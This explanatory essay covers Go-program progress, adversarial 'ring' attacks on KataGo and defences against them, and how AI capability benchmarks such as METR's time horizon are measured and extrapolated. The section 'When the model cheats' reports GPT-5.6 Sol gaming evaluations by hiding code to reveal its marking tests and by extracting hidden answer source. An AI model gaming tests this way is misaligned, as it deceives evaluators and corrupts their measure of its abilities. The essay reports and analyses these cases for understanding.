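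### Why speed did not help

A traditional game program looks ahead. It lists its legal moves, the replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. If a position has b legal moves on average (the branching factor), looking d moves ahead means examining about bᵈ positions. A machine k times faster can examine k × bᵈ in the same time, so the extra depth is

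Δd = ln k / ln b.

The usual estimates of b, the average number of legal moves in a position, are about 35 for chess and 250 for Go. A thousandfold gain in speed, which takes 20 years at one doubling every two years, therefore lets a program search 1.9 moves further ahead in chess and 1.25 in Go.

Real programs do better by skipping moves that can't matter. Suppose a program has found a move that gains five points. If it then finds that the opponent can hold the gain from another move to three, it can drop that move without examining other replies. McCarthy noticed this shortcut in 1956, and others developed it into alpha-beta pruning. At best, pruning reduces the number of positions to about its square root, which doubles the extra depth to 3.9 moves in chess and 2.5 in Go. Grace cites an estimate that a chess program has to run six times faster to look one move deeper, which is close to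 the square root of 35. The same calculation for Go gives a factor of 16.

The branching factor can't be the whole explanation, because by this calculation Go programs should still have gained almost two thirds as much depth as chess programs. The larger obstacle was scoring the positions at the end. A chess program can count the pieces on each side, which is crude but often right. Extra depth then pays off, because a few moves later the program can see that it has lost a piece. In tests from the 1970s that Grace describes, each extra move of depth added about 200 Elo points to a chess program of moderate strength. (Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players: a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games, and a lead of 200 about 76%.)

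All Go stones are alike, and counting them is a poor way to judge who is winning. A player has to judge which groups will survive and which loosely held areas will become territory, and this can depend on fights that end dozens of moves later. Searching two moves deeper hardly helps a program that still scores the resulting positions badly.

Programmers tried to write human judgement into the scoring. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe how GNU Go, the best program built this way, matched positions against a database of useful patterns. Whenever the program made a tactical mistake, someone added a pattern to prevent it. As the patterns multiplied, they interacted unpredictably and could make the program weaker, and faster hardware could not fix the contradictions between them.

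McCarthy's missing idea, analyzing each fight separately, would have saved much computation. Suppose a position contains five fights with ten sensible moves in each. Looking four moves ahead on the whole board means examining 50⁴, or 6.25 million, sequences. Looking four moves ahead in each fight means examining 5 × 10⁴, or 50,000. But fights in Go are rarely completely separate, and programs handled their interactions badly.

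According to computer-go.info, faster processors had little effect on the strength of Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, just before the new method arrived, while chess programs kept using them to look deeper.

### Judging a position by random games

In 2006 programmers found a way for a computer to score a position with little knowledge of Go. The computer plays random legal moves for both sides from that position until the game ends, when counting the score is easy. It repeats this many times and records how often each side wins. If Black wins 70% of the random games, Black is probably ahead. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen find it surprising that this works, since the program spends most of its time making silly moves.

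Monte Carlo tree search combines these random games, or playouts, with looking ahead. It builds a tree of positions one at a time, and each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, at each point choosing the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n). Here n is the number of earlier rounds that tried the move, w is how many of them the player making it won, N is the number of rounds that reached the position, and c is a constant the programmer sets.
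2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position with a move it hasn't tried, it adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays a random game from there to the end.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the counts for every move on the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

The first part of the selection formula favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose that after 100 rounds move A has won 60 of 90 and move B 5 of 10, with c set to 1. A scores 0.67 + 0.23 = 0.90 and B scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the program tries B next. If B keeps winning half its games, the program tries it about twenty more times before returning to A. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the rule, called UCT, in September 2006. It came from research on how to divide money among slot machines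 with unknown payouts.

This method can use almost any amount of computing power. The random error in a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n, so 100 playouts leave an error of about five percentage points and 10,000 leave half a point. More playouts don't remove the bias caused by bad random moves, but the growing tree reduces it, because the program chooses moves inside the tree carefully. The tree also grows deepest along promising lines of play, so the program no longer has to search all 250 moves at every turn. Many processors can run playouts at the same time.

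Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, writes that for the first time the strength of a Go program scaled with hardware. Experiments that Grace reports support this. One group gave the program Pachi more and more playouts per move and measured its rating against another program. A 2008 project did the same with MoGo and a much weaker program, FatMan. Each doubling of computation added roughly 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, so a program would beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time. The gain shrank with each further doubling.

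### From nine stones to an even game

Within two years programs were beating professionals at handicaps the Ing programs had never managed, and against stronger opponents. These games from computer-go.info trace the advance:

| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap stones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | MoGo | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | 9 | Program lost |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 | Program won |
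| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | Program won |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 | Program won |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 | Program won |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 | Program won |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone and Zen | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | One win each side |

A single game is weak evidence of strength, and professionals won many other games at the same handicaps. Even so, programs clearly improved up to 2012, after which their progress against professionals nearly stopped. Crazy Stone beat one 9-dan player with a four-stone handicap in March 2014 and lost to another with three stones in March 2015. In November 2015 the program DolBaram was still playing a 7-dan professional at handicaps of four to six stones, and it lost two of three games.

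By then another program had already won an even match. In October 2015 AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none, but DeepMind didn't announce the result until January 2016. That March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, who was ranked first in the world at the time, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

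Other teams soon caught up, as the games of the 9-dan professional Chou Chun-Hsun show. In February 2009 he gave MoGo seven stones and won three games out of four. In July 2016 he still beat Zen while giving it two stones. A year later he played two even games against Zen and two against another program, CGI, and lost all four.

AlphaGo kept the tree search but replaced much of the random guesswork with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. A **policy network** gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against versions of itself. A **value network** estimates who will win from a position. It does this quickly and without playing the game out, which programmers had never managed to write rules for.

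The networks change two of the four steps. In selection, the program now chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result of the move so far and P is the probability that the policy network gives it. A move that the network considers hopeless gets almost no attention, so the effective branching factor falls from 250 to a handful. In simulation, the program uses the value network's estimate. The 2015 and 2016 versions averaged it with the result of a quick playout, and later ones dropped playouts altogether.

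Later programs, beginning with AlphaGo Zero in 2017, also learned without human games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of training for KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The program plays itself, choosing each move by tree search. Training then adjusts the network's policy to choose those moves directly and its value estimate to predict who won. The next games use the improved network, so the same amount of search finds better moves, which become the new training target. A program can keep improving with more computing power this way as long as search finds better moves than the network's first choice.

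### How much of it was hardware

The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and many graphics processors (computer-go.info gives 48 in one place and 176 in another). The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* notes that this was far more computing power than any earlier Go program had reported, and argues that on equal hardware the improvement over earlier programs would probably have been much smaller. Most of the extra power came from the graphics processors, since MoGo had already run on 3,200 ordinary processor cores in 2008.

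Grace's report was an early attempt to measure algorithmic progress in six fields, including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers. MIRI, the research institute that published it, defined algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware (MIRI 2013). Grace found that Go programs improved by a little under one stone a year in the Ing challenges and about one stone a year on an internet server where they played people. The Go data don't meet MIRI's definition, because the hardware varied and programmers tended to use better machines for important tournaments.

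Her figures still allow a rough estimate. A stone is worth about 100 points on the European rating scale. If computing power doubles every two years and each doubling adds 100 points, faster hardware accounts for about half a stone of improvement a year, and better programs for the other half. This estimate applies only to programs that use tree search with playouts, and the improvement may be smaller against people than against other programs.

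In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to measure directly how the strength of Go programs depends on computing power. They collected 104 results since 1990 for which they could find the computing power, worked out each program's rating from its opponent's rank and the handicap, and fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of computing power. Ten times as much computing power went with 246 more Elo points, or about 74 per doubling. In chess, a tenfold increase went with almost the same gain, 242 points. But computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs and only 49% among Go programs. A Go program's rating was typically about 400 points, or four handicap stones, from the line.

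We can't tell from these numbers how much of the progress was due to hardware. Programs and computers both improved over the same 30 years, so a line fitted to computing power alone also picks up the effect of better methods. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have proved by experiment that more computing power improves performance. For Go, the playout experiments show this only for programs after 2006. Faster processors did little for the hand-coded programs before then, and a single line through both periods fits neither well.

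The growth figures are also inconsistent. Thompson and colleagues report that the computing power of Go programs had grown about a hundred billion-fold since 1990 and had doubled every year. Doubling every year from 1990 to 2017 gives growth of about 130 million-fold, which is smaller by a factor of almost 800. The larger figure may compare the smallest and largest programs, and the doubling rate may come from the fitted line.

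Two games on computer-go.info come closer to a controlled comparison. In 2012 Zen beat the professional Yongil Ha at a festival in Neyagawa, Japan, with four handicap stones and a 30-core network of computers. Zen also lost to a 6-dan professional with four stones that year, so that handicap was about its level. In 2016 Zen beat Ha again at the same festival, also at 30 seconds a move, but with no handicap. It ran on one server with a single consumer graphics card and used only seven processor threads. So Zen had gained about four stones in four years without a large cluster. Two games are thin evidence, but they suggest that AlphaGo's advantage did not come mainly from the size of its cluster. DeepMind's own results also support this. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialised AI chips and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which used 48.

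Hardware was nevertheless essential. The graphics card in Zen's server could do far more arithmetic than the 30 cores of 2012, but GNU Go would not have benefited from it. Neural networks need the kind of arithmetic that graphics cards do quickly, and training them takes an enormous amount of it. Training KataGo's later networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. Nobody could have done that much computation in 1990, even with a complete description of the method.

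Dividing the credit into percentages is misleading because speed helped little without the new methods, and the methods would have achieved little at 1990 speeds. Pascutto thinks that after the discovery of Monte Carlo tree search, "inevitable increases in the speed of hardware" would have kept making the machines stronger. The stall between 2012 and 2015 suggests that routine hardware improvements were not enough on that timescale, at least against professionals. It ended when programmers added neural networks.

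McCarthy was therefore right that Go programs lacked ideas, but the idea he had in mind was dividing the board into smaller positions, and neither of the methods that worked, tree search and neural networks, does this explicitly. Both also rely on heavy computation, which McCarthy regarded as a sign that programmers didn't understand the task. Go refutes the claim that more computing power improves performance whatever the method. It fits Moravec's weaker premise that progress has to wait for affordable computing power, but we can't tell from the growth curve when someone will find the methods to use that power.

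### Strategies that beat the strongest programs

Go programs now beat the best human players in ordinary play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, sorts the programs into three generations: hand-coded programs at medium amateur level, tree search with playouts at strong amateur level, and tree search with neural networks, including AlphaGo and its successors, far above any human. Thompson and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero at 5,135 Elo points and the human champion Shin Jinseo at about 3,800, a gap at which the human should win about one game in 2,200. By 2020 superhuman programs ran on phones, and players routinely used them to find mistakes in their own games. People have also learned new strategy from programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which went against centuries of accepted wisdom.

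Yet these programs lose to opponents that play Go badly. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look inside it. The training worked like this:

- The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
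- When looking ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
- It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, once it was winning often enough.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and trained a new adversary.

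The second adversary found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo surround one of its groups, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. More computing power helps KataGo against this attack, but slowly. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. After about eleven doublings, at ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%.

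Amateurs easily beat both adversaries, even though the adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings can't represent this circle, because they give each player one number and imply that the player with the higher number usually wins. Human experts have also learned the ring strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several of the strongest programs. Gailly had similar success against HandTalk, but the programs are now superhuman in every ordinary game.

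*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the attack. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun using in December 2022, started a small fraction of the practice games from positions that contained the ring. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The third replaced the type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the way KataGo's network processes the board.

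Each defended program did well against the attacks it had trained on, and each lost to newly trained ones:

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
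| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computation used for the program it beat. The ring also beat the new type of network, which rules out the old network design as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way may never encounter certain positions that a much weaker player would think of creating.

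The defences helped somewhat. Attackers won less often against them, especially when KataGo searched more, and training the attack from the final round took 26% as much computation as training the defended program. But a program that had learned to handle one variation on the ring often failed at the next, even though the variations look almost the same to a person and are equally easy for a person to handle.

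In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, Cohen offers an explanation similar to McCarthy's. The ring and the group inside it each have only one eye, so which of them survives depends on how many free points each has. A person works out that local fight and then reassesses the whole board. In a Go program, look-ahead and the network's judgement are separate, and the program can't settle a local fight once and reuse the answer. It has to work out the answer again in every line it examines, mixed with moves elsewhere on the board. If Cohen is right, programs became superhuman without the ability McCarthy thought they lacked, and the ring attack works because they still lack it.

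## Choosing a measure of performance

Growth in computing power can overstate progress, as it did for the hand-coded Go programs, or understate it when algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. At the sixfold rate, better algorithms would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 200 over three years, but a graph of training computation would not show this improvement.

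Many forecasters therefore measure what systems can do. This shortens the link premise, since they only have to guess what level of performance would count as machine intelligence, not how much computing power a mind requires. But operations per second have no built-in maximum, while a test stops measuring progress once systems reach the top score. An operation also means the same thing in 1990 and in 2026. If test makers change the tasks, a rise in scores may only show that the test got easier. A test also needs a unit that means something to people who have never seen it.

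### Percentage scores

For years, companies tracked progress with standardised exams in subjects such as mathematics and law, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts. A percentage score can't exceed 100, so its curve has to flatten however fast the models improve. Suppose the score depends on the gap between a model's ability and the test's difficulty through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and ability rises by exactly one unit a year:

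| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Someone who saw only the scores would report a breakthrough around year 4 and a plateau by year 8, even though ability improved at a constant rate. Scores can also miss progress at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

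Converting each score p to its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), undoes the distortion and recovers the middle row of the table, but the method is unreliable for scores near 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 right answers to 99 raises the log odds by 0.70, about as much as going from 50 to 67, so a single lucky guess can look like a large advance.

Faulty questions make matters worse by lowering the highest possible score without anyone noticing. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software faults and automatic checks decide whether the repairs work. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole test, had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. If those checks rejected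 every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 84%, and models nearing that score would seem to be reaching the limit of their ability. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Scores could therefore level off while models kept improving, or rise because models remembered answers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch deals with ceilings by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues explain the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) is

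score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, and every test has α = 1. An early model scores 88% on the easy test, so its ability is 2. It scores 27% on a new, harder test, so that test's difficulty is 3. A later model that scores 73% on the harder test therefore has an ability of 4. Epoch can keep adding harder benchmarks without starting a new series, as long as enough models take both the old benchmarks and the new ones.

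The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while reducing every α to match. Ho and colleagues fix the zero and the unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the frontier (the best model at each date) gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch's published index is a rescaled version on which GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 about 150. By Epoch's count, the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which is close to the paper's estimate for roughly the same period of 0.69 units, or about 16 points, a year.

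The index has plenty of room to rise, but its unit is hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a score of 3 means, and suggest thinking in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They also assume that one number can describe a model, but Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicts and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight.

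Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also cautioned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Headroom doesn't solve that problem, because a combined index covers only the kinds of tasks included in its tests.

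### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure uses a more familiar unit, hours of human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures it:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, and falls back on estimates where it has no reliable times.
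2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and computation. Automatic checks decide whether it succeeded, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the curve as

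p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms this is the same as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1. It has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. As Ge and colleagues note, the horizon has no upper limit, whereas accuracy does.

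METR (2026) published the first five readings below in January, using an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Lee (2026) reports the reading for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and The Decoder reports the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
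| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper bound |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to about a fifth, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are somewhat too high. The error is small compared with the width of the intervals and tiny compared with the rise from minutes to hours.

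A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the code before, two hours. Someone who knows the project would often need less time, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

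### How the scale shapes the trend

Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's horizons and found that a simple formula fits them fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

Each additional 0.55 units of ability, a year's progress at the frontier, therefore multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. Starting from GPT-4's score, steady progress gives:

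| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability score | 1.60 | 2.15 | 2.70 | 3.25 |
| Time horizon | 3.8 minutes | 29 minutes | 3.6 hours | 28 hours |

The imaginary models' ability scores lie on a straight line, but their horizon grows by 25 minutes in the first year and by a day in the third. Whether their progress looks steady or explosive depends on which row one plots.

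The choice of measure needn't change a forecast. A task of 167 hours, about a month of work, corresponds to an ability of 3.74 under the formula. At 0.55 units a year, a model at GPT-5's level would reach that in two years. In hours, the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three, which would have to grow 55-fold. At 7.6-fold a year, that also takes two years. The dates differ only if the forecaster assumes a different pattern of growth, for instance by drawing a straight line through the hours. So we learn little from calling a trend "exponential" until we know the unit, and anyone who finds the curve in hours more alarming than the line in index points is reacting to how the trend is plotted.

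Equal steps on METR's scale also may not be equally hard. METR's curve treats every tenfold increase in task length as the same step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for AI. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the horizon could partly reflect models crossing that easier range.

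### Half the time or four times in five

A person who hands work to a machine usually wants it to succeed more than half the time. Setting p to 0.8 in METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1, and a sixteenth when β = 0.5. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

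The 80% horizon does not separately confirm the trend, because it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explains that this curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it can't fit the results for easy and hard tasks separately. Suppose our one-hour model gets better at long tasks only, and the best fit moves from h = 60 and β = 1 to h = 90 and β = 0.7. Its 80% horizon drops from 15 minutes to about 12, though the model does no worse at short tasks. There is too little data to apply much stricter standards. With β = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, and METR says that measuring it accurately would take many more very short tasks.

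Changing the tasks can matter more than changing the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for AI agents on the company's own research tasks. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. A logistic curve fitted to the October figures gives a 50% success rate for tasks of a little over two hours and 80% for tasks of about 16 minutes, although the second estimate is far outside the range of the data. Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for similar figures from Google.

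Naam calculates that horizons on METR's scale, estimated from Epoch scores, are 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Part of the gap comes from whose hours are counted, because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, while METR's testers were new to the tasks. Naam puts that effect at up to tenfold, which would still leave a factor of three or four. Hours evidently aren't comparable across the two sets of tasks, so a forecaster shouldn't plot results from both on one graph.

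### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running short of them. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence to limit the upper end of its confidence interval. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

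With β = 1, a model with a 50-hour time horizon should succeed at 76% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 200-hour horizon at 93%. On five such tasks, they would average 3.8 and 4.6 successes, so a fourfold difference in horizon changes the expected score by less than one task. The time horizon has no ceiling in theory, but any particular set of tasks limits how long a horizon can be measured.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's earlier set of tasks, points out that only 14 were in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so solving one or two more noticeably changed the result. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which companies were training their models to do anyway. METR has since increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people have been timed on only five of the 31, and METR estimated the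 length of the others.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human times could matter. If the times were off in the same direction on every task, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thought, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from METR.

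Adding tasks creates another problem, because the measure no longer uses the same test throughout. When METR enlarged the set in January 2026, it also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, models could cheat, or the scoring had errors. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones mostly rose, so the trend became steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, which is probably true, but it accepts that what it measures has shifted slightly.

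### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores such attempts:

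| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which METR had no way of knowing. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

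The highest of the three readings is at least 24 times the lowest. By the formula that links horizons to ability scores, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier, so a forecaster could place GPT-5.6 Sol well above the trend or slightly below it from the same test results. METR does not consider any of the three readings a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Because that judgement relied partly on the trend, using it as new evidence for the trend would be circular.

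METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to researchers' daily work, and a model can't pass them by finding a hidden answer, because there isn't one. But people have to grade the results, and their standards would have to stay the same from year to year for the scores to form a trend.

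## Fitting a curve and carrying it forward

METR's measurements run from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from 2026. To turn a series like this into a forecast, a forecaster has to choose which models to include, how far back to go and what shape of curve to fit, then extend the curve to a future date and estimate how far off it might be. Forecasters who make different but reasonable choices get very different forecasts from METR's data.

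The most common method fits a straight line to logarithms. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, describe the steps:

1. Convert each date to the number of days since the series began.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each value, which turns exponential growth into a straight line.
3. Find the line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible.
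4. Divide ln 2 by the slope of the line to get the doubling time.

A slope of 0.00353 a day, for example, means a doubling time of 196 days. The forecast is the latest value multiplied by 2 raised to the power (days ahead / doubling time).

### The period

The doubling time depends heavily on where the data start. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives doubling times for three periods. The last column below shows the time horizon each would give for November 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

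| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

After one year, the highest forecast is about five times the lowest. After two years, the lowest forecast is 70 hours, or less than two working weeks, and the highest is about 1,600 hours, or most of a working year.

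The confidence interval around a doubling time doesn't cover this disagreement. For the data since 2023, METR's interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives a horizon of 26 to 57 hours after a year. Both the 19 hours and the 93 hours fall outside that range. METR's table gives no interval for the period since 2024.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, that suggestion rested on only six data points. The post accepts the faster rate but predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee extended the 2019–2025 trend and got a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. A month after making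 forecasts for the year, the employee found them much too conservative.

Fitting the line to a long period uses more data but averages over any real change of pace, while a short period can capture the change but a few unusual models can tilt the line. Anyone who looks at the graph first and starts the line where it seems to bend upwards will get a steep slope partly because of that choice. A good check is to run the forecast from several starting dates and report all the results.

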